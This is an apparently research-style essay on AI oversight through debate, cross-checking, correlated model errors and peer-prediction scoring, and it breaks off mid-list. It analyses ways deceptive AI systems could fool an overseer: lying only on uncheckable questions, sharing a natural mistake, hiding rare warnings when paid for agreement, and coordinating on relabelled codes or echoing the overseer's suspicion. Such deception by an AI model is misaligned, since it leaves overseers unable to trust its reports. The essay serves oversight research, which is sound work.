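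A relabelled truth is easier to expose. Suppose Alice swaps "prime" and "not prime" throughout. She claims 832 primes up to 1,000, with 405 in the lower half and 427 in the upper. Every subtotal adds up, because her figures are the true counts of the numbers that aren't prime. Her answers contain as much information as honest ones. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* (2003), make this point about medical tests and witnesses. If we know that a source always reports the opposite of the truth, we can learn as much from it as from a truth-teller. The totals don't reveal the swap, but the judge can detect it by asking whether 7 is prime, as long as Alice swaps the labels everywhere. A system that swaps its answers only on questions the overseer can't check will pass every test question.

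A player can also keep one false premise and adjust whatever conflicts with it. If Alice insists that 341 is prime, she has to deny that 11 × 31 is 341. The judge can then ask for 11 × 30, which is 330, and add 11, and Alice must deny one of these simpler steps as well. A system that blames change B despite error reports from the day before the change has more room to adjust than Alice does. It can say that the clock on the test server was a day slow, which would explain away every report with that server's timestamp. To challenge this, the engineer would need a record from another source, and the system would then need a second excuse.

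### What philosophers found out about coherence

Philosophers have discussed a version of this problem in the coherence theory of truth, which holds that a proposition is true if it coheres with some specified set of propositions. In 1907 Bertrand Russell objected that false propositions also cohere with sets of propositions. This is usually called the Bishop Stubbs objection, after Russell's own example, according to The Philosophers' Magazine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* gives the example that "Jane Austen was hanged for murder" fits one set and "Jane Austen died in her bed" fits another, so coherence alone doesn't show which is true. Preferring the largest or simplest set doesn't help, because two sets can be equally large or equally simple, just as Alice's subtotals for 171 and for 168 fill the same number of lines.

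Defenders of the theory reply that only sets people actually believe can count, and nobody believes the set in which Austen was hanged. The philosopher Ralph Walker answered that this reply relies on a fact about the world, which is what people believe. A made-up set could include the claim that people believe it. Philosophers still disagree about whether Walker is right, but the reply doesn't help the engineer, because her systems do assert the false set and she can't see what they believe.

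Russell may have been attacking a view that nobody held. According to *The Coherence Theory of Truth: Russell's Worst Invention?*, none of the philosophers whom textbooks list as coherence theorists deserves the label. But an overseer can still make the mistake Russell described without holding any theory of truth. *Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling* (2026) borrows a related distinction from Donald Davidson, in which coherence constrains a system of beliefs internally, while other requirements constrain it externally by connecting it to an objective world.

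A more modest claim is that coherence is evidence of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes a dispute about this between C. I. Lewis, whose witness example appeared in the previous section, and Laurence BonJour. Lewis thought that agreement between witnesses is evidence only if each witness is at least slightly credible alone. BonJour thought it was enough for the witnesses to be independent. Lewis was right on the standard probabilistic formulation of the dispute, because if each report is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, any number of independent reports leaves the claim's probability unchanged.

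The engineer's systems could easily be witnesses of this kind. Suppose all four changes are equally likely to be the cause, and both systems have learned to name whichever change she suspects. If she suspects B, they will say B whether or not it is the cause, so the probability of B stays at 25% after two matching reports or a hundred. If each system were slightly informative, and said B half the time when B was the cause and 40% of the time when it wasn't, one report would raise the probability to 29%, two independent reports to 34%, and ten to 76%. Agreement can therefore strengthen the evidence only if the systems' reports are already informative.

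Independence can also fail in two ways, which Bovens and Hartmann illustrate with a murder. One source reports that the killer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The reports fit together well, but that is little evidence for the story if the sources talked to each other beforehand, or if all three saw only the jacket and two of them inferred the knife and the affair from it. A single AI system answering twenty questions is much like the three who saw only the jacket. Once it has concluded that change B is to blame, it can derive the other nineteen answers from that conclusion, and they will fit together whether or not B is to blame.

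Suppose, though, that the sources are independent and somewhat reliable. One might hope that the more coherent of two stories would then be the more likely, other things being equal. Bovens and Hartmann (2003) and Erik Olsson (2005) each proved that no measure of coherence guarantees this. Bovens and Hartmann's formula shows how it fails. For three claims, each reported by a different source, the probability that all three are true is

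P = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³)

Here aᵢ is the probability, before anyone reports, that exactly i of the claims are false, and x is how likely a source is to make a claim when it is false, relative to when it is true. A low x means reliable sources. Compare two stories, each with a 10% chance beforehand of being wholly true:

| | Story 1 | Story 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that exactly one claim is false | 20% | 0% |
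| Chance that exactly two are false | 0% | 70% |
| Chance that all three are false | 70% | 20% |
| Probability after reports from good sources (x = 0.2) | 69% | 77% |
| Probability after reports from poor sources (x = 0.6) | 27% | 25% |

Story 2 is more likely if the sources are good, and story 1 is more likely if they are poor. A coherence measure depends only on the claims themselves, so it ranks the two stories the same way in both cases and must be wrong in at least one. Bovens and Hartmann therefore call one story more coherent than another only if it does at least as well at every level of reliability, which leaves some pairs unranked.

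Olsson's proof concerns two witnesses who make the same claim, and a listener who can revise her view of their reliability as the reports come in. He considers any measure that scores their agreement differently depending on how likely the claim was beforehand. For each such measure, there is some level of trust in the witnesses at which the less likely case gets the higher score.

These results show only that higher coherence doesn't guarantee higher probability. Meijs and Douven (2007), in *On the alleged impossibility of coherence*, suggest several ways for defenders of coherence to avoid them, and other critics have questioned what the proofs hold fixed when they compare two stories. In computer simulations that the encyclopedia describes, higher coherence went with higher probability in most cases, for almost every established measure. Incoherence is also useful, since two contradictory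 answers can't both be true, however reliable the systems are.

### The cost of keeping up a lie

The best defence of premise 4 is that a lie becomes harder to maintain as the overseer can check more of its consequences. If each check independently has a 10% chance of exposing a particular lie, the lie passes ten checks about 35% of the time and fifty checks about 0.5% of the time. A true answer passes them all, provided the checks are sound.

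Irving and colleagues have some evidence for this. In their experiment, two programs saw a picture of a handwritten digit, and one argued for the right digit while the other argued for a wrong one. The judge, also a program, saw only the pixels they revealed. When they revealed six pixels in all, the honest program won 74.4% of the time if the liar could win with any wrong digit the judge settled on, and 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name one wrong digit at the start. With four pixels, the figures were 59.7% and 85.2%. Committing to one digit made the liar much less likely to win, even though it could choose the digit with the best chance.

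Irving and colleagues played a game in which people argued over whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog. In their example, Alice truthfully says that one spot is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has claimed the picture shows a dog, has to say that the spot is a blade of grass. Alice replies that a narrow rectangle around the spot would then have green at the top or bottom. Eventually they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice reveals to the judge. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but they played it only informally and left proper experiments for later.

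In both games the players couldn't fake a pixel. Irving and colleagues say that debate works only if what the players reveal can't be a lie, since two players can't usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody ever shows the coin. The difficulty of keeping a lie consistent helps an overseer only if some of the lie's consequences concern facts she can observe herself. A false story about a fault in a program has many such consequences if the engineer can run the program, but it may have none if the fault happened once, on a machine that no longer exists.

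The checks also have to miss different errors. In the prime debate, 341 would pass the flawed test even if the judge ran it a thousand times. Suppose the judge adds a second test that uses 5 in place of 2, counts 5 itself as prime, and requires every number to pass both. Now 341 and 645 fail, but 561 still passes, so a false total of 169 survives. Using 3 instead of 5 would have caught all three, and no false total would survive until the range reached 1,105, which passes with both 2 and 3. But the judge would already have to know something about the exceptions to know that 3 was the better choice.

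A lie close to the truth is easy to maintain because few of its consequences are false. In the digit experiment, most of the lies that worked were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. It was particularly easy to persuade the judge that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. Irving and colleagues think this was because the programs could reveal only the pixels that formed part of the digit. An honest program could have disproved an 8 by showing a black pixel where an 8 would have been white, but the rules didn't allow it. A false claim that change C was partly to blame, along with B, would also be easy to maintain, since everything else the system said about C would be true.

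Finally, telling the truth can take more work than lying. Alice can reach the false answer 171 just by counting the numbers that pass the judge's test. To defend the true answer, she has to know which of those numbers aren't prime, factor each one that Bob picks, and persuade the judge to trust a multiplication over the test. If the overseer's checks are flawed, the honest system has to keep explaining why its answers don't fit them.

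## Shared misconceptions

According to Premise 3, players can give the same false answer only if they arrange it. The misleading line in the error log is a counterexample, because it can lead both of the engineer's systems to report D honestly and without arranging it.

The premise could still be a good approximation if such cases are rare or if an overseer can recognise them. Researchers have found that AI systems make the same mistakes far more often than chance would explain.

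### When agreement is evidence against an answer

Suppose the two systems err independently, but always give the same popular wrong answer when they err. If each system is right 70% of the time, an answer they agree on is true 84% of the time, as calculated earlier. The table gives this probability for other levels of accuracy, and for three systems that all agree.

| Chance that each system is right | Chance that the answer is true if two agree | Chance that the answer is true if three agree |
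| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 70% | 84% | 93% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 16% | 7% |

If two systems answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is right only 30% of the time, an answer they agree on has only a 16% chance of being true, compared with 30% for one system's answer. This follows from Condorcet's result about juries. When each juror is more likely to be wrong than right, adding jurors makes the majority more likely to be wrong. An engineer who sees only that more systems agree will therefore grow more confident as the answer becomes less likely to be true.

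The general condition doesn't require independent errors. Let p be the chance that the first system is right. Let r be the chance that the second system gives the same answer when the first is right, and w the chance that it gives the same answer when the first is wrong. Then

P(true | they agree) = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·w)

Suppose two systems are each right with probability p, and the second repeats the first's answer with probability r when that answer is true and w when it is false. Agreement makes the answer more likely to be true exactly when r is greater than w. If the systems err independently and there is only one wrong answer they ever give, r is p and w is 1 − p, so both have to be right more than half the time. If their errors spread evenly over three wrong options, w falls to (1 − p)/3, and they only have to do better than guessing. If they always err together and give the same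 wrong answer, r and w are both 1, and agreement is no evidence that the answer is true.

The relevant accuracy is the systems' accuracy on the question at hand, which can differ a lot from their average. Suppose each system is right 90% of the time on two thirds of the engineer's questions. On the other third, something like the misleading log line tends to lead both to the same error, and each is right only 30% of the time. Their average accuracy is still 70%, and their errors on any particular question are independent. But the answers they agree on are true 77% of the time instead of 84%, and 96% of the false answers they agree on come from the difficult third. Across all the questions, their errors also have a correlation of 0.38, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Two systems can therefore look dependent on each other because the same questions mislead them both.

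### How often AI systems make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, collected the answers of 349 language models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, pairs chose the same one 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have nine wrong options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance.

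Suppose two systems are each right 70% of the time and err independently, but pick the same wrong option 60% of the time when both are wrong. An answer they agree on is then true 90% of the time, compared with 94% if their errors were spread evenly across the wrong options. If they also tend to err on the same questions, as in the example where a third of the questions are difficult, it is true about 85% of the time. Agreement would still halve the engineer's error rate, from 30% to 15%, but she would expect 6% if she assumed the systems were independent.

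Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that allows for accuracy. Two very accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure, called CAPA, compares their agreement with what independent models of the same accuracy would show:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

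Observed agreement is the probability that the two models' answers match if each model's answer is drawn from its own probabilities over the options. Expected agreement is the probability that they would match if the models erred independently and spread their errors evenly. Expected agreement for the engineer's two systems is 52%, so if they agreed on 76% of questions, their CAPA would be (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.5.

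Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. An overseer therefore can't count on better systems to make premise 3 safer, because although they make fewer mistakes, the mistakes that remain are more likely to be shared.

Several studies report error correlations on other kinds of task. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models on general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges picking the better of two responses. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models estimate quantities.

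| Task | Source | Average correlation between two models' errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed questions | Chen | 0.46 |
| Harder multiple-choice questions | Chen | 0.38 |
| Judging, frontier models from different companies | *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 0.42 |
| Judging, one frontier and one open-weight model | *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 0.07 |
| Forecasting | *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 0.77 |
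| Estimating quantities | *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 0.64 to 0.67 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the correlation covers the size and direction of errors for forecasts and estimates, but only whether an answer is wrong for the other tasks. Forecasters also share some error whatever they do, because an unlikely event surprises all of them in the same direction. However, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, so unlikely events can't be the whole explanation.

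Correlations between pairs can also hide the most important cases, those in which every system is wrong. Suppose three systems answer four questions. In one scenario, all three are wrong on question 1, and a different one is wrong on each of the other questions. In another, all three are right on question 1, and a different pair is wrong on each of the others. In both scenarios, each system is wrong twice and each pair is wrong together once. Pairwise comparisons therefore give the same results for both, but only the first scenario contains a question that every system gets wrong.

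Chen gave competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on 5.2% of them. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.3%. The 5.2% represents only 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. The models also need not have given the same wrong answer when they all failed, since a mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers. Even so, no method of choosing among their answers could have been right on those problems.

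*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question about Colombian law wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but 15 models guessing at random among four options would include a right answer about as often, so this is weak evidence for the study's claim that the group collectively knows the answer.

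When every model gives the same "wrong" answer, the answer key may be wrong. An audit in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* flagged 5.5% of the key as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the models' shared errors only slightly.

### Why the mistakes coincide

The simplest cause of shared misconceptions is shared training data. Language models learn from much the same public text, so they are all exposed to the errors that people often repeat. TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) uses 817 questions to measure how far models repeat human falsehoods. Feedback in training can add to the problem if human raters hold the same misconceptions and reward answers that match them.

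Shared architecture also matters, though less than one might expect. Kim and colleagues found that two Hugging Face models built on the same base architecture chose the same wrong option about 8 percentage points more often than other pairs, and that models from the same company did so about 7 points more often. On Helm, sharing a company added only 2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average chose the same wrong option about 13 points more often. Goel and colleagues studied models with a different architecture, Mamba, and concluded that changing the architecture may not be enough to make mistakes more diverse.

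Developers also train models on the outputs of other models, which can pass mistakes from one model to the next. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, partly to keep this from distorting their results, and still found that mistakes grew more alike as capability rose. Training on outputs could still contribute to this trend, because a developer can use another company's outputs. Kim and colleagues found that two models on Helm, one from Google and one from the company Writer, chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions they both missed. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

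Some overlap comes from the questions themselves. If a question has one tempting wrong option, models with nothing in common will still choose it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares the overlap between two models with the overlap that each question's most attractive wrong options would produce anyway. When the engineer is looking for a remedy, replacing one system can help if both have learned the same errors, but not if the log would mislead any system that reads it. The cause doesn't affect how she judges whether an agreed answer is true, because r and w already include both effects.

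These causes also apply when a weaker trusted model replaces the overseer. Kim and colleagues found that a judge model overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark the answers of 39 others. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its own family as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. After controlling for accuracy, Goel and colleagues still found that judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. They note that this is a correlation, and that a causal test would need a way to make a model less similar without also making it less capable, which nobody has yet.

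### Letting the systems discuss the answer

Systems that share a mistake may not catch it by discussing their answers. In *Multi-LLM Debate*, Estornell and Liu studied a procedure in which several models answer a question, read all the answers, and answer again, over several rounds. They call it debate, but it has no judge and no loser, so a model gains nothing by attacking a popular answer.

In one mathematical account, a model infers an underlying idea from the question and the answers it reads, then answers according to that idea. Each answer multiplies the weight of the idea that best explains that answer. Suppose a system privately thinks C is four times as likely as D, and treats each answer of D from another system as twice as likely if D is right as if C is right. After two such answers it is undecided, after three it prefers D by 2 to 1, and after ten by 256 to 1. That would be sensible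 if the ten systems had worked separately. If they are copies of one model that all read the same log, their ten answers provide about as much evidence as one, and the system should still prefer C.

Estornell and Liu prove three results from this account:

- As the number of identical copies grows, the chance that a round of discussion changes the leading idea falls to zero.
- As the number of similar answers grows, the idea behind them comes to determine the next answer, whatever the question was.
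- The expected share of correct answers at the end falls as more of the models share a misconception.

The proofs assume that a model's answer depends only on the idea it has inferred and its own settings, which may not be true of real models. The first two results also describe the limit of very many answers. But an experiment supports the general pattern. Estornell and Liu showed a model 11 answers to a question, varying how many of them gave one answer picked at random. The more of the 11 gave that answer, the more likely the model was to repeat it.

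Discussion helped on average. Six copies of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, improved from 53% to 88% on arithmetic, probably because correct sums match while wrong ones differ. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions about popular misconceptions, they improved only from 61% to 63%. When Estornell and Liu kept only the most varied and relevant answers between rounds, and had a model look for and correct misconceptions in them, the TruthfulQA score rose to 69%.

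Later work has reached similar conclusions with other methods. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* treats a group discussion like a physical system and predicts a sudden shift to a shared bias once the models' tendency to conform passes a threshold. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found that it makes little difference which models in a group can read each other's answers, and that some groups confidently agree on false claims. It tested only small models, with at most 9 billion parameters. It recommends checking pairs of models on claims known to be false before relying on a group.

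### Whether a natural mistake is always available

The mistakes discussed so far were honest, but a system that knows the truth could also give a natural wrong answer on purpose. Some researchers have hoped to prevent this by asking a system the same question twice, in different words, and having it explain its reasoning each time. A lying system would have to invent two consistent explanations that lead to the same false answer, which seems hard even for a very capable system.

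AI safety researchers disagree about how much this achieves. Some object that a lying system would choose a mistake that someone could easily make, and present the reasoning that leads to it. The engineer's system might know that the log line is misleading and still argue from it, and a second copy would probably do the same. The system might also give whatever argument seems most natural to her, knowing what that argument overlooks, or repeat an error that most human experts believe. Two copies could easily arrive at any of these separately.

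Skeptics of the objection ask whether such a mistake is available on nearly every question. They argue that it would have to be, because an overseer who catches a system lying even occasionally can investigate and retrain it. The objection also depends heavily on how often a natural mistake leads both copies to the same lie. If they lie on 50 questions and match 90% of the time, the chance that they match on all 50 is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If they match 99% of the time, the chance is about 60%.

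The calculation makes the overseer's task look easier than it is, because a mismatch doesn't prove a lie. In the earlier example, two honest systems with independent errors disagreed on 48% of questions, which is too many for the engineer to investigate. A lying system could also lie only on questions where the natural mistake is obvious, though it would then have fewer chances to lie, and its copy would have to choose the same questions.

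The overseer could also look for tempting mistakes herself and examine those points closely. To agree on a false answer, the systems would then need a mistake that people don't notice but both copies find obvious, or one that survives close examination. The engineer could start with the log, since two systems could easily converge on any misleading line there.

The objection doesn't require a natural mistake on nearly every question. Its proponents mainly worry that on some important questions, false answers will earn more reward than true ones, so systems will settle on them without any plan to deceive. They claim only that solving the problem takes more than asking twice, not that it is very hard.

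### Using more varied systems

If similar systems make similar mistakes, the natural remedy is to ask different ones. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) gives the best evidence for this. It tested several ways of picking a correct solution from 12 candidates that one strong model produced for each problem. Picking the solution supported by agreement among different models worked best on nearly every benchmark, which the study attributes to the models' less correlated errors. Where the gap was widest, this method succeeded on 56.7% of problems, compared with 36.7% for choosing the strong model's most frequent answer. Chen also found that a varied group beats repeated answers from one model when the models are equally good.

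Systems that are both different and good are hard to find. The pairs with the least correlated errors in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* combined a frontier model with a less accurate open-weight one. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) found something similar when models sorted political texts into categories. In one dataset, the average pair of chatbot-style models both misclassified 52% of the texts that at least one of them misclassified. If their errors had been unrelated, the figure would have been 13%. RoBERTa, an older model with a different design, shared only 24% of its errors with them.

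A weaker judge can still be a useful partner if its errors are independent. Two judges that each pick the better of two responses 90% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.42, are right about 95% of the time when they agree. Replacing one of them with a judge that is right only two thirds of the time, but whose errors are independent, gives a pair that is just as reliable when it agrees. However, this mixed pair agrees on only 63% of questions, compared with 90% for the strong pair. Even a very varied group can't help with the problems that all 67 of Chen's models failed.

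### Choosing the surprisingly popular answer

Using varied systems makes shared errors less common. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed a way to find the right answer even when most people share an error. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and the rule is then to "select the answer that is more popular than people predict".

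In their example, the question is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people say yes because Philadelphia is a large, well-known city. According to Sasahara's notes on the paper, people who say yes think nearly everyone will agree with them, while people who say no expect to be in the minority. Suppose 65% say yes and predict that 90% of people will say yes, while 35% say no and predict that 75% will say yes. The average prediction for yes is then about 85%. Only 65% say yes, so "no" is more popular than predicted, and the rule chooses it.

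The rule works because people who know the truth often also know the popular error and expect others to make it, while people who hold the misconception have no reason to expect disagreement. MIT News reported that the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote across questions on state capitals, general knowledge, skin diagnoses and art prices.

The rule could even give the engineer the right answer in the earlier case, where the first system knows that C caused the fault but expects the second, misled by the log, to answer D. If each system reports its own answer and predicts the other's, the first answers C and the second answers D, but each predicts that the other will answer D. C is more popular than predicted, so the rule chooses it. This works only if the engineer doesn't reward the systems for matching, because that would give the first system a reason to answer D as well.

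The rule can fail when its assumptions about the voters don't hold. Suppose 20% of people believe a false fringe theory. They know that most people reject it and predict that 15% will accept it, while everyone else predicts 5%. The average prediction is 7%, so the rule picks the fringe theory because its actual support is higher than predicted. An overseer who sees only the votes and predictions can't tell whether the minority is well informed or just knows that its view is unusual. A system that wants a false answer chosen could also give that answer and predict that few others will.

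*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) tried the rule on language models and found it no better than a majority vote. The paper estimated each model's predictions from correlations between the models' answers instead of asking the models. It suggests that the rule corrects biases that are much weaker in language models than in people. The 87% overlap on Colombian law makes that hard to accept as a general explanation. The rule also needs a minority that knows the truth and expects the others to miss it, and there may be no such minority among models that have all learned the same error.

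## Paying AI systems for answers that predict each other's

Peer prediction scores an answer by how well it helps to predict another participant's, not by whether the two match. Someone who proposes such a score could be claiming any of three things:

- Honesty is an equilibrium, so a player who expects the others to be honest does best by being honest.
- Honesty is the best-paid equilibrium, so the players can't all earn more by settling on a different one.
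- Honesty is the equilibrium that players reach in practice.

In the engineer's first game, honesty was an equilibrium, but it tied with "always say A". When systems are less certain, rewarding agreement can stop honesty from being an equilibrium.

### When an honest system expects to be outvoted

Suppose the engineer has two systems review every new change separately and report "safe" or "risky". Each system judges 80% of changes safe. Problems are easy to miss, so when one system judges a change risky, the other still judges it safe 60% of the time. Both therefore judge a change safe 68% of the time, both judge it risky 8% of the time, and they disagree the remaining 24% of the time.

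If the engineer pays for matching reports, a system that has found a problem matches 40% of the time by reporting it and 60% of the time by saying "safe". It earns more by hiding the problem, even if the other system is honest and neither system is weaker or misled. Paying for matches therefore discourages rare warnings, which are the reports the engineer most needs.

Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) give the general reason in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*. An observation can make a participant more confident that others have seen the same thing, yet still leave her expecting to be in the minority. Finding a problem doubles the chance that the other system has found one, from 20% to 40%, but that is still less than half.

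### A score based on the change in prediction

The engineer could pay each system this score instead:

log P(peer's answer | my answer) − log P(peer's answer)

The second term measures how likely the peer's answer was before anyone looked at mine, and the first measures how likely it was afterwards. The score is positive if my answer made the peer's answer less surprising. With natural logarithms, the review example has three outcomes:

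- If both say "risky", the first report raised the chance of the second from 20% to 40%, and each system earns log(0.40/0.20), or +0.69.
- If both say "safe", the chance rose only from 80% to 85%, and each earns +0.06.
- If they differ, each loses 0.29. A "risky" report lowers the chance of "safe" from 80% to 60%, and a "safe" report lowers the chance of "risky" from 20% to 15%, which is the same proportion.

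A match on the rare answer therefore scores more than ten times as much as a match on the common one. The table gives the average score for each combination of judgment and report when the other system is honest.

| What the system judged | What it reports | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risky | "Risky" | +0.10 |
| Risky | "Safe" | −0.08 |
| Safe | "Safe" | +0.01 |
| Safe | "Risky" | −0.14 |

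A system now does better by reporting a problem it finds, and loses by inventing one. Honesty is an equilibrium because an honest answer leads to the correct forecast of the peer's answer, and the logarithmic payment is highest, on average, when the forecast is correct. Economists call such a scoring rule "proper."

Whether honesty is also the best-paid equilibrium depends on where the probabilities come from. The engineer could calculate them once, from how honest systems behave, and keep using them, or she could update them to fit the systems' actual reports.

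| What both systems do | Average score with fixed probabilities | Average score with updated probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report honestly | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Always say "safe" | 0.061 | 0 |
| Always say "risky" | 0.693 | 0 |

With fixed probabilities, two systems that always say "risky" earn about 25 times as much as honest ones. If one switched to "safe", it would lose 0.29 each time, so always saying "risky" is also an equilibrium. With updated probabilities, a report that never varies is certain in advance. Both terms of the score are then log 1, or 0, so the systems earn nothing.

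In information theory, the average score with updated probabilities is called mutual information, and it measures how much one answer tells you about another. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) credits Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck with showing in 2019 that honest reporting is optimal whenever a participant's pay is, on average, a mutual information. This follows from the data processing inequality, which implies that garbling an answer can't make it more informative about something else. For example, if one system hid half the problems it found, its average score would fall from 0.028 to 0.012.

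### Three ways to get the probabilities

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced peer prediction in 2005 as a way to get honest feedback, such as product ratings, when nobody can check it. As Kong and colleagues describe the method, the person running the game already knows how participants' observations are related. She uses each report to forecast what a randomly chosen participant will report, then pays for that forecast using a proper scoring rule. Honesty is an equilibrium, but the probabilities are fixed, so the method has the same weakness as the first column of the table.

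Kong and colleagues illustrate this with a restaurant that satisfies each customer with some fixed probability, equally likely to be anywhere between 40% and 80%. Under a standard scoring rule, an honest customer earns about 0.53 on average if satisfied and 0.51 if not. If every customer says "satisfied" regardless of the meal, each earns 0.715 according to the paper's payoff matrix. The restaurant game has seven equilibria, and any game of this type with two possible answers has between seven and nine. In one of the restaurant game's equilibria, dissatisfied customers always say so, while satisfied customers say they are satisfied only 95.5% of the time.

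Kong and colleagues try to make honesty "focal", meaning that it pays every player strictly more than any other equilibrium. Schelling's puzzle about naming a sum of money showed, however, that players don't always expect each other to choose the equilibrium that pays the most. Kong and colleagues' method first adjusts the scoring rule so that honesty pays more than any other equilibrium in which reports carry some information. It then fines each participant whenever all the others give the same answer. Participants can't avoid the fine by changing their own answers, so it doesn't affect what they choose to report, but it lowers the payoff of the equilibrium in which everyone always says "satisfied".

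The method also fines honest participants who happen to agree, so it needs enough participants to make that rare. Kong and colleagues calculated that 30 would be enough in one fairly unfavourable case. They note that no such method can work with two participants, so an engineer with two systems couldn't use it. Using the method also requires knowing the probabilities in advance.

Dražen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, published in 2004, gets the probabilities from the participants. Each gives an answer and predicts how common every answer will be. The main part of the score is then

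log(share who gave this answer / share the participants predicted, on average)

The average here is a geometric mean, and a separate part of the score rewards accurate predictions. The surprisingly popular rule from the previous section makes a similar comparison, but uses it to choose one answer rather than to pay people for their answers.

Suppose 40% of a large panel judges a change risky. As in the earlier example, members who judged it safe predict that 15% of the panel will say "risky", and those who judged it risky predict 40%. The geometric mean of the panel's predictions is 22%. "Risky" is more common than predicted, so everyone who said it earns log(0.40/0.22), or +0.59, while those who said "safe" lose 0.21.

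Prelec's method doesn't require anyone to know the probabilities beforehand. But Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, point out two weaknesses. The method works only with a very large number of participants, and Prelec proved only that the honest equilibrium pays at least as much as the others, so some of them might pay exactly the same.

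A language model trained on enough text can estimate directly how likely one answer is given another, so neither the engineer nor the participants have to supply these probabilities.

### Why a relabelled truth earns the same

Suppose the two reviewing systems swap their words, so that each says "safe" when it has found a problem and "risky" when it hasn't. If the probabilities are updated to fit their reports, "safe" becomes the rare word. When one system says it, the chance that the other does too rises from 20% to 40%, and a match earns +0.69, as a match on "risky" did before. Every combination of judgments earns what it did when the systems were honest, so the average is still 0.028. The score depends on which reports occur together and how often, not on what the words mean.

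With four options there are 24 ways to assign the letters A to D to the four changes, one letter each. One of these is honest, and the other 23 are codes that pay exactly the same. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that no method can avoid this entirely if whoever runs it doesn't know the probabilities. For any non-trivial method and any such code, there is some setting in which the code pays at least as much as honest answers.

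They also designed a method that comes as close as this result allows. It pays each participant more for agreeing with others but pays the group more in total when its members disagree. Participants who have colluded can predict each other, so each is tempted to agree, which lowers the group's total. Under this method, honesty earns strictly more than any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy, except the codes.

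Kong and Schoenebeck dismiss the codes as "intuitively unnatural and risky", since using one takes extreme coordination. Systems that learned English from much the same text can all use "risky" for risky changes without arranging it, while none of the 23 codes stands out from the others. This focal point argument is better than the general argument that truth is focal, because ordinary meaning only has to distinguish the truth from scrambled versions of it. The payments already keep "always say A" from beating honesty, as it did when the engineer paid for agreement.

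The payments deal with this problem, however, only if each system has nothing else to report. The proofs consider only players that report their own answer, garble it or recode it. Real systems know other things, and they agree on some of these more reliably than on the cause of the fault. Suppose each system is right about the cause 70% of the time, with independent errors spread evenly over the wrong options. Honest answers then earn an average of 0.17. If both systems can also tell which of four changes the engineer suspects, and she suspects each equally often, they each earn log 4, or 1.39, when both report her suspicion instead.

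The engineer can remove this incentive by making sure that whoever calculates the probabilities also knows what she suspects. The peer's answer would then be certain before anyone read mine, and I would earn nothing by repeating her suspicion. To do this, she has to know which hints she has been giving.

### A small model that predicts the answers of larger ones

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, turn peer prediction into a way to score and train language models. Their method has two groups of models. The participants answer questions, and the experts, which can be much smaller, estimate probabilities. For each question:

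1. Every participant writes its own answer.
2. The algorithm takes every pairing of participants, calling one the source and the other the target, and repeats the next three steps for each expert.
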